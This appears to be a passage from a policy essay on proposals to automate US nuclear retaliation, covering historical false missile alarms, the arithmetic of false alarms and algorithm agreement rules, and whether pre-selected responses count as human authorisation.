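The same kind of machine can protect a country or help it take territory, depending on what triggers it. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, responds to nuclear explosions on Russian soil, while the system in the experiment responded to NATO aircraft over Estonia. Outsiders cannot inspect the program, so they might not know if its owner changed the trigger.

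Schwartz and Horowitz identify several circumstances in which a government might automate. It might fear decapitation by a stronger nuclear power, which was the Soviet motive. It might expect AI to speed up conventional warfare so much that the country could lose before its leaders reacted. Or it might already be losing a conventional war and turn to nuclear threats to save itself. In the last case, automation would support coercion rather than protect against a first strike.

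Scholars disagree about how much nuclear coercion achieves. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence. They count the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, as a failed attempt at nuclear blackmail. In Rodriguez's podcast interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani also see a limit to what one nuclear power can force another to give up, because a country will run very high risks to keep its territory or its government. Automation might raise that limit for a place like Estonia, which matters more to Russia than to some of its defenders, but it would probably do much less against a country defending itself.

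Automated threats would also have a drawback for the government that used them. In the public samples, they made people more supportive of military spending than ambiguous threats did. Schwartz and Horowitz note that this drawback might come years later, while the coercive benefit would be immediate, so a leader in trouble could easily ignore it.

Lowther and McGiffin complain that growing Russian and Chinese arsenals help those countries coerce the United States into backing down. Their dead hand would do little about the threat in the experiment, because Russia was threatening Europe and the system responds to strikes on the United States. An American system could in principle respond to attacks on allies, though Lowther and McGiffin don't propose this. Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would trade New York for Paris, and an automatic response would prevent a president from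 refusing. But it would also commit the United States to a nuclear war that its president might want to stay out of.

Despite their findings, Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automated launch for NATO countries. They want nuclear powers to strengthen the forces that could survive a first strike instead, which would reduce the temptation to automate out of fear. They also want NATO to rehearse its response to an automated threat and governments to threaten sanctions against any country caught building such a system.

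### Turning on automatic mode in a crisis

Lowther and McGiffin hope that announcing automatic mode in a crisis would make an adversary hold back. The announcement might also calm the American side, as Yarynich thought Perimeter would calm Soviet leaders. An adversary who understood this would have less reason to expect an American first strike.

That benefit depends on the adversary seeing the switch as defensive. A country planning a first strike would also want an automatic response, to answer whatever enemy weapons survived and to protect its leaders' ability to retaliate, so the announcement would look the same in both cases. An adversary that could tell the system was not yet on might also decide that it had to attack before retaliation became certain. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) define strategic stability as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to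 escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. They warn that new technologies can create incentives for preemption, and the hours before an expected switch to automatic could create the same incentives.

Governments have misread less threatening signals. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz, drawing on a declassified report by an American presidential advisory board, write that Soviet officials fed it data that mostly confirmed their existing fears. In 1983 its output contributed to a scare in which Moscow raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during Able Archer, a NATO exercise. An American president who turned on automatic mode in a real confrontation would give Moscow a better reason for alarm.

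*Waltzing into uncertainty*, an article on AI and nuclear deterrence, warns that not all countries understand deterrence the same way and recommends agreed transparency measures. An American president could explain automatic mode in advance, describe what would trigger it and promise to turn it off when the crisis ended. An adversary would then better understand what switching to that mode meant, but would also know more about how to deceive or avoid the system.

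### Limited attacks, mistakes and other machines

Lowther and McGiffin propose a response to "any strike" on the United States. This might include one missile launched by mistake, a limited strike intended as a warning or an attack by a third country. If a Russian crew launched a missile by accident, Moscow could call Washington within minutes. A president might believe the caller and wait, even if it meant losing a city. Under an automatic system, the response would already be authorised. Pre-selected responses could include doing nothing after a single launch, but an adversary who learned this would know it could launch one missile without retaliation.

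Any fixed reply has the same problem. Lowther and McGiffin worry that Russia and China can move up and down Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, a sequence of steps from a crisis to all-out nuclear war, in ways the United States cannot. An automatic response would not give the United States more steps, and it would set the next American step before anyone could judge what the adversary intended. Keeping the replies secret would prevent the adversary from planning around them, but the adversary also could not tell which attack would bring the heaviest response, so the system would deter less precisely.

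If two countries had automated systems, there would be a further danger that the systems could escalate a conflict before people could stop it. The usual comparison is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs drove down the American stock market within minutes. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists among the risks that analysts see in combining AI with nuclear weapons the possibility of bypassing human "firebreaks", the points at which people can stop a conflict from growing.

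Suppose that both countries respond automatically to incoming missiles. A false alarm causes one country to launch, and the other correctly detects the attack and launches in return, although nobody in either government has decided to fight. If the second country's system waited for explosions, as Perimeter reportedly does, its leaders would have about half an hour to learn of the mistake, though they could not stop the first missiles from landing. In Lowther and McGiffin's design, a president has to switch the system to automatic, so two such systems could not escalate a diplomatic quarrel by themselves. They would react to each other only once both were on and one had reported an attack, correctly or not.

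### Ending a war

A nuclear war might stop after a few weapons had been used if both sides had leaders who could agree to stop and forces that would obey them. Automatic mode makes this harder. A president who survived could switch it off only if he could still reach it. If he was dead or out of contact, the system might keep retaliating for each new launch, including one by an enemy crew that had not heard of a ceasefire.

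Unfired weapons also give a country something to bargain with. A government can offer to hold back a second strike if its enemy does the same. A large fixed response would use up weapons that the president might have wanted to keep, and would give the enemy less reason to spare what remained.

Defenders of a dead hand can answer that, even without one, a decapitation strike kills the people who would negotiate. An attacker who wants to be able to end the war should therefore leave the leaders alive, and a dead hand gives it another reason to do so. This is a fair argument against attempting decapitation. But if someone did attempt it, a successor might emerge hours later, after the automatic response had already made the war much larger.

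### Weighing deterrence against accidents

Nobody has the numbers needed to test the fourth premise, that the system would prevent more harm than it caused. But one can still calculate how safe automation would need to be for a given benefit. Let p be the yearly chance of a decapitation attack, f the fraction by which automation reduces that chance, and a the amount automation adds to the yearly chance of an accidental launch. If an attack and an accidental launch would do equal harm, automation reduces expected harm only if a is less than f × p.

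If p is 1 in 1,000 and automation halves it, a has to stay below 5 in 10,000. That is an average of less than one accidental launch in 2,000 years. Other inputs give very different limits:

| Yearly chance of a decapitation attack | Share of it that automation removes | Harm of an accidental launch, compared with an attack | Yearly chance of accident must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Half | Equal | 1 in 200 |
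| 1 in 1,000 | Half | Equal | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Half | Half as great | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Half | Twice as great | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | One tenth | Equal | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Half | Equal | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | One tenth | Equal | 1 in 100,000 |

History does little to narrow the estimates in the first column. Since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, no country has attempted a nuclear decapitation strike on the United States. If the yearly chance of such a strike had been constant, 77 years without one would make a figure above about 4% unlikely, but would fit 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million almost equally well. The second column depends on how much doubt about American retaliation an automatic system could remove. Submarines at sea and successors elsewhere already limit that doubt, so one tenth seems more plausible than half. If the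 switch to automatic retaliation frightened adversaries into attacking, the figure could be negative, and no accident rate would be low enough to justify the system.

Automation should also be compared with the best alternative, because the United States could reduce the same risk in other ways. Suppose that mobile command posts and better communications would cut the chance of an attack by 40% without adding any risk of accident, and that adding automation would bring the total reduction to 50%. Automation would then account for only 10 percentage points of the reduction, and the limit would fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000.

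The assumption of equal harm favors the dead hand in one respect. A decapitation strike that prevented retaliation would devastate one country, but a dead hand would retaliate and devastate the attacking country too. If every death counts equally, halving the chance of an attack while doubling its toll gives no benefit, even if the system never makes a mistake. This is the extreme case, since the United States might well manage to retaliate without automation. A president who counted only American lives would ignore deaths in the attacking country, but for the world as a whole, automation makes failures of deterrence worse.

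The acceptable daily risk of an accident also depends on how many days a year the system is in automatic mode. If it ran all year, a yearly limit of 5 in 10,000 would allow a daily chance of accident of about 1 in 730,000. If presidents instead used it for ten days a year on average, and half the risk of attack fell on those days, the yearly limit would drop to 2.5 in 10,000, but the daily limit would rise to 1 in 40,000. Using the system only in crises therefore makes the requirement easier to meet, although crises are also when real missile tests, dispersing bombers and jammed sensors are most likely to cause it to make errors.

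The limit would have to be lower still if an American system encouraged Russia to build one that also fired on warning. If each system had a 3 in 10,000 chance per year of launching by mistake, each would meet the limit of 5 in 10,000 by itself. But a mistaken launch by either would set off the other, so the combined chance of an accidental war would be about 6 in 10,000 per year.

Engineers could not prove from operating experience that a system met such a limit. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance of an accident was below 5 in 10,000, the United States would have to run the system for about 6,000 years without an accident. Engineers would instead have to rely on how the system handled simulated attacks and real alarms. If it had to classify 100 ambiguous events a year, it could mistake no more than 5 in a million of them for an attack and still meet the limit.

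## How often automated attack warning would be wrong

American officers dealt with about a hundred ambiguous events a year at the end of the 1970s. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 78 conference calls in 1979 about detections that might have threatened North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. Over the same 18 months, duty officers held another 3,703 calls about harmless detections and changes to the sensors. They referred four of the possible threats to senior commanders and none to the president.

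In automatic mode, Lowther and McGiffin's algorithms would do this sorting and call in a person only when their results differed. Past false alarms suggest what the algorithms would face. The American false alarms are well documented because the government has declassified what the defense secretary told the president about them. Accounts of the two best-known Russian cases depend largely on what participants chose to say afterwards.

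### Real objects mistaken for an attack

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack with a certainty of 99.9%. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) traces the alarm to the rising moon. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses, so it can match the echo to a later pulse and register an object much closer than the moon.

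Accounts of the next few minutes differ. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* described a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on the runways. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), officers quickly realized the report was false. Nikita Khrushchev was in New York that week for a United Nations meeting, and some retellings say this helped them dismiss it. Scientists corrected the fault within weeks, but Wright stresses that none of the system's designers had thought of the moon.

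Three algorithms reading the Thule radar would all have received the same echo and would probably all have classified it as an attack. Today an infrared satellite would show that nothing had been launched. In War on the Rocks, Lowther and McGiffin praise the existing practice of checking warnings with a second kind of sensor and write that adding algorithms would not remove the need for it. They do not say whether automatic mode would wait for the radars before authorising a strike. This matters most when satellites raise the alarm, because the radars may need another ten minutes to check it.

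Soviet satellites gave a false warning on 26 September 1983, reporting one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that an American first strike would have involved more than five missiles, that he did not trust the satellites because they were new, and that the ground radars had found nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glow of rocket engines.

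Petrov's report mattered because if he had endorsed the alarm, his superiors would have had only minutes to decide whether to believe it. Popular accounts go further and say that he prevented a nuclear war on his own, but he had no authority to launch anything, and Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that no leader would have acted on data from a single warning system.

Algorithms reading the same infrared data could all have made the same mistake. If automatic mode had waited for the radars to confirm the attack, nothing would have happened. Otherwise, the software would have found the scenario closest to a five-missile attack and authorised the response. Petrov doubted the warning because he thought the United States would not start a war with so few missiles, but the matching software would have treated five missiles as a small attack.

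The alarm of 25 January 1995 was caused by a real rocket, so better detection would not have prevented it. Norwegian and American scientists had launched the rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Moscow in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews, who saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Popular accounts say Yeltsin was on the verge of launching, but some specialists doubt this and suspect that he played up the episode while the war in Chechnya was going badly.

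The United States had a similar scare in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Officers use a missile's early track to estimate a "fan", the area where it might come down. One fan covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). William Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. Five months earlier, officers had telephoned him at four in the morning after a falling rocket body had appeared on radar as a submarine missile off Oregon. He told Brzezinski that the call was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

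In both the Norwegian and the Kuril cases, accurate algorithms would have correctly detected a rocket launch. To rule out an attack, the system would then have had to predict the target from a short track, or have information about a research programme or a training exercise. A longer track usually makes the target clear, but a system built to save minutes has less time to collect one.

### False data inside the warning system

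On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a mass missile attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's written explanation for President Carter, which said that a simulated attack used for testing had got into the live display. The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also received some data straight from the sensors. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. They judged the warning false in less than six minutes. NORAD nevertheless launched ten fighters, and the president's flying command post took off without him.

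This false alarm occurred while NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack. Nobody could explain how the results moved to the regular display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that engineers could not reproduce the failure. The National Security Archive calls the usual account, in which somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion.

Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, writes in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200, and that Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president. The Archive connects this with the November alarm, and UPI (2019) also puts that alarm at 3 a.m. But Gates may have combined two false alarms, because the hour and numbers in his account resemble those of 3 June 1980, when an alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and SAC's screens showed 200 and then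 2,020 missiles.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 false alarm for a real attack, because a realistic exercise supplies all the data a real attack would. Whether the AI would have made this mistake depends on where the false data entered the system. In 1979 the sensors' own feeds contained no false data, so algorithms reading those feeds would have found no missiles. If the algorithms had read NORAD's processed data, or if the test data had replaced the sensor feeds, they would all have reported a mass attack.

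The June 1980 fault was in a device that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts. To test the lines, the device constantly sent a message reporting zero missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. SAC's screens showed two missiles and then 200, and its crews ran to their bombers and started the engines. Hart and Goldwater found that officers doubted the warning within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the missile counts did not change as they would in an attack, and the counts differed between command posts.

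The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that NORAD then installed a software check, which failed to catch the same error three days later. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD had been running the equipment as it had on 3 June, hoping to find the fault. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail in tests, though Hart and Goldwater list an engineering analysis that identified the chip as the cause.

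An agreement rule would not have helped in June 1980, because the error arose after the computers had finished their analysis. If the software that matches attacks to the president's pre-selected responses had received its data over the faulty line, it would have looked for the response to 200 submarine-launched missiles. Such a fault is easier to manage than radar mistaking the moon for an attack. NORAD later added error-checking codes that detect altered digits, and changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack report with zeros in it.

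Officials disagreed about how dangerous these incidents were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because trained people evaluated the data at every step and only they could order action. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". It also found that false events were still occurring, although NORAD had addressed the known causes. Both judgements are reasonable, since starting a bomber's engines is a serious reaction but still several human decisions away from an attack. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same faults could have had worse results during a crisis, or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests.

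### Why most alarms would be false

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a system examines 100 harmless but ambiguous events a year and correctly rejects 99.9% of them. It will raise a false alarm about once every ten years. If a real attack happens once every 1,000 years on average, and the system always detects it, then in 1,000 years the system will raise about 100 false alarms and detect about one real attack. Any given alarm therefore has about a 1% chance of being genuine.

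In general, if real attacks occur at a yearly rate a and false alarms at a yearly rate f, the share of alarms that are genuine is a ÷ (a + f). All the rates in this table are illustrative:

| Situation | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 10 years | 1% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 10 years | 50% |
| Severe crisis that also triples false alarms | 1 in 10 years | 3 in 10 years | 25% |
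| Calm, with a system 100 times more accurate | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 years | 50% |
| Calm, with a system 1,000 times more accurate | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years | 91% |

Lowther and McGiffin would have the president turn on automatic mode only in a crisis, when an alarm is much more likely to be genuine. This is a point in favour of their switch, but with these figures, half the alarms in a severe crisis would still be false.

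A second sensor can make a warning much more reliable. Suppose that a satellite raises an alarm in calm times, when the odds are 100 to 1 that it is false, and a radar then confirms the attack. If the radar detects 95% of real attacks and confirms one false alarm in 1,000, its confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by 950, and the chance that the attack is real rises from 1% to about 90%. If the same cause can produce false signals in both sensors, so that the radar confirms one false alarm in 100, the chance is only about 49%.

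People can use evidence that no sensor provides, as Petrov did. A president might know that the supposed attacker's leaders are at a public ceremony, or that its bombers are still in their hangars. Programmers could include some of this information in an automatic system, but they would have to anticipate which facts will matter.

### When three algorithms agree

Lowther and McGiffin's main protection against false alarms is to require that several algorithms "of differing design" all agree. They do not say how many. Suppose there are three, and each wrongly reports an attack in 1% of ambiguous events. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million events (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). At 100 events a year, that is one false alarm in 10,000 years, which is within the earlier example's limit of 5 errors in a million events.

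If a tenth of each algorithm's errors are shared by the other two, all three will be wrong together about once in 1,000 events, or once in ten years. Nearly all of these failures come from the shared errors, so adding a fourth algorithm with the same weakness would hardly help. To stay within the limit, the three could share no more than about one in 2,500 of their errors.

Requiring all three algorithms to agree also makes the system more likely to miss a real attack. If each independently misses 5% of real attacks, there is about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) that at least one will miss any given attack. If nobody with authority is alive to settle the disagreement, about one attack in seven would bring no automatic response.

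Engineers could instead let two out of three algorithms decide. With the same illustrative figures, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | False alarms per million ambiguous events, independent errors | The same, if a tenth of errors are shared | Real attacks not recognised automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| One algorithm alone | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5% |
| Two of three agree | About 300 | About 1,240 | 0.7% |
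| All three agree | 1 | About 1,000 | 14% |

If errors are independent, requiring all three algorithms to agree is far safer than accepting two out of three. If a tenth of errors are shared, requiring all three prevents only about a fifth of the false alarms that the two-out-of-three rule lets through, and it misses about 20 times as many attacks. Lowther and McGiffin's rule of requiring all three is therefore good only if their algorithms almost never make the same mistake.

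The American alarms included both kinds of error. In June 1980 the faulty digits appeared at random, so the command posts' screens contradicted one another and officers soon became suspicious. In November 1979 the same false attack appeared on several screens at once, and officers recognised it as false only by checking data that had not passed through the shared system.

Algorithms of different designs may share training recordings, a sensor, or a false assumption made by everyone on the project. Shanahan adds that errors can spread when several AI models are connected. Suppose an intelligence program misclassifies a troop movement as preparation for war, and its report raises the warning system's estimate of the probability that a heat source is a missile. An officer would see two programs indicating an attack, although the second had relied partly on the first.

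The agreement rule would work better if it required different evidence as well as different software. One algorithm could read infrared data, another radar data, and a third could check the messages passing between them. Automatic mode would then have to wait for the slowest sensor, losing much of the time that Lowther and McGiffin want to save.

### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

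Developers would have no recordings of a nuclear attack to learn from, so they would have to train the algorithms on test launches, conventional missile strikes and simulations. High scores on simulated attacks would show only that the system could recognise what the simulator produced. If the simulator's programmers had misjudged how many missiles an enemy would fire, or what a satellite would detect after a nuclear explosion nearby, the training data and the tests would contain the same mistake. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole command system in a real crisis. He considers exercises and wargames essential but insufficient.

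More realistic training simulations would reduce this problem, but officers would find them harder to recognise as simulations if they reached a live display. The 1979 alarm happened because simulated attack data did so.

Enemies also build new weapons, which an automated system may misidentify. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. This works best for missiles that satellites have often observed. A program trained to sort objects into known categories may classify a new missile as harmless or a new research rocket as a missile. The Norwegian rocket in 1995 was reportedly larger than the ones Norway had launched before, which helps explain why Russian crews did not recognise it.

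An enemy might deceive the software. O'Brien argues that adversaries have every incentive to flood sensors with false or misleading data before a crisis, and that sensors and communications may come under attack once it begins. He contrasts this with the board game Go, in which a computer always has the exact position of every piece. Researchers have also shown that carefully chosen changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, can make a machine-learning program misclassify it. A change that causes an error in one program often does so in others trained on similar data, so an agreement rule offers limited protection. Using this method against a warning satellite would be much harder than editing a picture, because an enemy would have to alter a real heat source or break into the data link, but the enemy would have years to prepare and would need to succeed only once.

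Machine-learning programs often attach a confidence score to each result, and an officer could easily misread it. Suppose developers train a program on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it gives a new event a score of 99.9%. If the program works exactly as intended, an attack is 999 times more likely than a harmless event to produce the data it received. But if there is one attack in 1,000 years and 100 harmless ambiguous events a year, only about one event in 100,000 is an attack. The new event then has about a 1% chance of being an attack, the same as in the earlier calculation.

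Developers can correct a score for the rarity of attacks, but they have to guess how rare attacks are, and the right figure changes in a crisis. They would normally check the result by counting how often events with a given score turned out to be attacks. With no attacks to count, they can confirm only that the program gives low scores to harmless events of familiar kinds. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues more generally that people can recognise bad output only if they can compare it with the truth. It adds that the reasoning inside an advanced machine-learning system is usually incomprehensible to people. An officer with five minutes left could not learn from the program why it had given an event such a high score.

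Fixed rules avoid some of these problems because an engineer can read them and predict what they will do, but they are no better at handling events the engineer never imagined. The false alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1980 all occurred in systems without machine learning.

### Using AI to catch false alarms

The same techniques could make warning more reliable if officers used them to check alarms. Agahi, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reports that Northrop Grumman, a defense contractor, was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software estimates whether an object is a missile from information such as its speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, announced plans for software that would combine data from satellites,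 radars and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss.

Other programs could look for faults in the warning system. AI can learn a sensor's normal readings and alert officers to unusual ones. In June 1980 such a program might have immediately detected that the missile counts contained only zeros and 2s, or that one command post's numbers did not match another's. It could also have compared every reported launch with the sensors' data, as officers did by eye. Simple software could have done much of this too, and NORAD installed some such software after 1980.

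There is still little evidence for these benefits. Agahi describes what the Northrop software is meant to do and what would follow if it succeeded, but gives no error rates from operational use. Fewer false tracks would save officers much routine work, but the dangerous alarms have come from rare and unfamiliar causes, which are the hardest for a program trained on past events to handle. Agahi also warns that recognising a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, because that judgement depends on political and military circumstances about which the software may lack information.

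Using AI to question an alarm is safer than using it to authorise a response, because nobody can undo a mistaken launch. If the software wrongly suggests that an attack is real, officers can still check the sensors. Wrongly suggesting that a real attack is false would be a serious failure, because the president might lose the chance to launch before the missiles land, but the submarines would still be able to retaliate. Brown worried in June 1980 that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one, and Hart and Goldwater doubted whether officers could have handled a genuine attack that began while they were tracing stray data.

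The alarms of 1979 and 1980 give some support to Lowther and McGiffin's appeal to redundancy, because a second data path revealed that the first was wrong. Brown told Carter in 1979 that this made the episode reassuring, but he also credited a design that let people override computer mistakes. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) explained that the system's automated parts would sometimes produce misleading warnings and that the Pentagon had therefore built in human safeguards. The redundancy that worked included people comparing the evidence and deciding whether to believe it. In automatic mode, people would do that only if the algorithms disagreed.

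Defenders of automation can fairly reply that people make mistakes too. Human carelessness probably contributed to the 1979 alarm, since GAO blamed lax test procedures. The 66 years since the Thule alarm without a mistaken US launch also do not establish that the risk was low. If the yearly chance of a mistaken launch had been 1%, the United States would still have had about an even chance of avoiding one for that long. Nor does anyone know how well officers would recognise a real attack, because they have never faced one. Officers have, however, rejected warnings caused by the moon, a test program and a broken chip, none of which the system's designers had prepared them for. Lowther and McGiffin would need to show that their algorithms could do the same with the next unfamiliar event, and they have not proposed a way to test this.

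## What counts as human authorisation

The officers who rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could compare several sensors and had the authority to declare the warning false. In Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, a president would choose the responses earlier, in peacetime. They think this means a human still makes the decision. Whether they are right depends on what a person has to do, and when, for a launch to count as a human decision.

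### Degrees of human involvement

One way to tell the possibilities apart is to ask what would happen if sensors reported an attack and everyone with authority then did nothing.

- **A person decides at the time.** Somebody with authority learns of this particular attack and orders a response. If everyone does nothing, no weapon leaves.
- **A person may veto.** The system launches after a set delay unless somebody with authority stops it. If everyone does nothing, the weapons leave.
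- **A person decides in advance by rule.** Somebody with authority has said which response should follow which kind of attack. Another person or a machine later judges whether such an attack has happened.
- **A person delegates to another person.** A leader gives a subordinate the authority to launch, and the subordinate decides at the time.
- **No person decides.** Nobody with authority has approved either the response or the activation of the system.

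In today's American procedure and in manual mode, a person decides at the time whether to launch. Pre-delegation passes that decision to another person, and so does Perimeter as Yarynich described it, because the bunker crew may choose not to fire. In Blair's 1993 account, the General Staff set a rule when it activated Perimeter, and the machinery detected whether the rule's condition was met.

In automatic mode, people also decide in advance by setting a rule, and algorithms judge whether its condition has been met. A British letter that orders retaliation sets a rule too, but the submarine commander judges whether the government still exists. Automatic mode would include a veto only if the president had a guaranteed period in which to stop the strike, and Lowther and McGiffin's proposal does not guarantee one. No known arrangement removes humans from every decision, but a valid launch order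 sent out by a software fault would involve no human decision.

### Whether a pre-selected response is a presidential decision

In peacetime, a president could spend days deciding whether to retaliate against a nuclear attack, rather than minutes. He could hear generals and lawyers debate the choice, and change his decision later if it troubled him. If good decisions need time and advice, deciding in advance is better than deciding during an attack.

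People also often give authority in advance. A will disposes of property after the person who wrote it has died, and Eisenhower's instructions let commanders launch without asking him. If a president can authorise a strike by instructing a general beforehand, defenders of automation can reasonably ask why he can't do it by instructing a machine. He would also decide again close to the event, when he switched the system to automatic. And a president who decided during an attack would have less freedom than people may assume, since he would mostly be choosing from a book of options that other people wrote.

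The comparison with a general fails in one respect, because a general can judge whether the president's condition holds and can decide that something unforeseen has happened. Under automatic mode nobody makes these judgements, so the president's peacetime decision about a category of attack has to authorise the response to a specific attack he never saw.

The exercise also removes the president's uncertainty about whether the attack is real. His advisers tell him that 200 missiles are on their way, and he decides on that basis. In a real crisis, he would learn only that a warning system had reported 200 missiles. He could try to allow for this by setting a threshold, such as a 95% probability that the attack is real, but he would then be relying on the designers' guess about how often attacks happen as well as on his own judgement.

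An advance medical directive shows another limit of prior authorisation. Doctors follow a directive when the patient can no longer speak for himself, but automatic mode would carry out the president's earlier decision even if he were conscious, in contact and trying to make a new one.

Pre-selection therefore comes close to authorising a particular strike when the attack plainly matches a scenario and nobody can reach the president. In other cases, whoever wrote the software makes much of the decision.

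### Three hard cases

Suppose satellites detect a single missile rising from the Pacific, and no country admits to firing it. A pre-selected response needs a target, so the system must either assume an attacker or do nothing. A president deciding at the time could wait for intelligence about whose submarine had been in the area. The president could also order in advance that the system refer any attack of unknown origin to a person. But a single missile aimed at Washington might be the decapitation strike that the system exists to deter, and it might leave nobody to make the decision.

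A new president who has not done the exercise raises a simpler problem, because the system then holds either no choices or those of a predecessor who is now a private citizen. Only the president has the authority to order a launch, and it is strange to say that he has ordered a strike he has never heard of, even if defenders could point out that executive orders stay in force until a new president revokes them. The same problem arises when an attack kills a president and the vice president succeeds at once. Engineers could solve it for newly inaugurated presidents by locking automatic mode until each had made his own choices. But the same lock would disable the dead hand when a vice president succeeded during an attack, which is when its supporters most want it to work.

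Engineers could end up making the choice when an attack resembles two scenarios. Suppose that in scenario A, four missiles head for a bomber base, and the president chose a strike on one airfield. In scenario B, 20 missiles are in flight, half of them aimed at warning radars. He took that for the start of an all-out war and chose a far larger strike. The real attack has eight missiles, half of them aimed at radars. It is closer to A in number, differing by four missiles rather than 12, but the share aimed at radars is the same as in B and 50 percentage points higher than in A.

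To find the "closest" scenario, the software needs a rule for trading one kind of difference against the other:

| Weight given to 10 percentage points of difference in targets | Distance from A | Distance from B | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to one missile | 4 + 5 = 9 | 12 + 0 = 12 | Strike on one airfield |
| Equal to two missiles | 4 + 10 = 14 | 12 + 0 = 12 | Far larger strike |

Doubling one weight turns a limited reply into a general war. The president could approve the weights, but few presidents would foresee the effects of changing them. A safer rule would refer any close match to a person, though that again assumes somebody is available.

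### What an approval step has to do

These cases seem to favour manual mode, in which a president must approve the strike, but approval prevents a mistaken launch only if the president rejects the false alarm. Let f be the yearly rate of false alarms that reach the president, and q the chance that the president rejects one. Mistaken launches then happen at a yearly rate of f × (1 − q). If a false alarm reaches the president once every ten years on average and the president rejects 90% of them, the average wait for a mistaken launch is 100 years. If the president rejects only 5%, the wait is about ten and a half years, barely longer than the ten years expected with no approval step.

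Refusing to authorise a response to a real attack is also a mistake, but a less serious one while submarines can still retaliate. The practical question is what determines q. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, imagines an automated chain that starts with sensor data and ends with a confident recommendation to a national leader. Lin points out that the leader is "in the loop" but has nothing to judge by except what the system has told him. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt, would make refusal even less likely.

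### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers cannot test presidents in a nuclear crisis, so the evidence comes from easier tasks. In the largest military study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, which could be wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

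Participants switched their answers in 23% of rounds. When an AI advised them, those with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time, those with a modest background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge produces the most trust. However, their measure counts all switches, including sensible ones made after good advice. Many participants also had little judgement of their own to give up, since they averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five in the untimed practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin.

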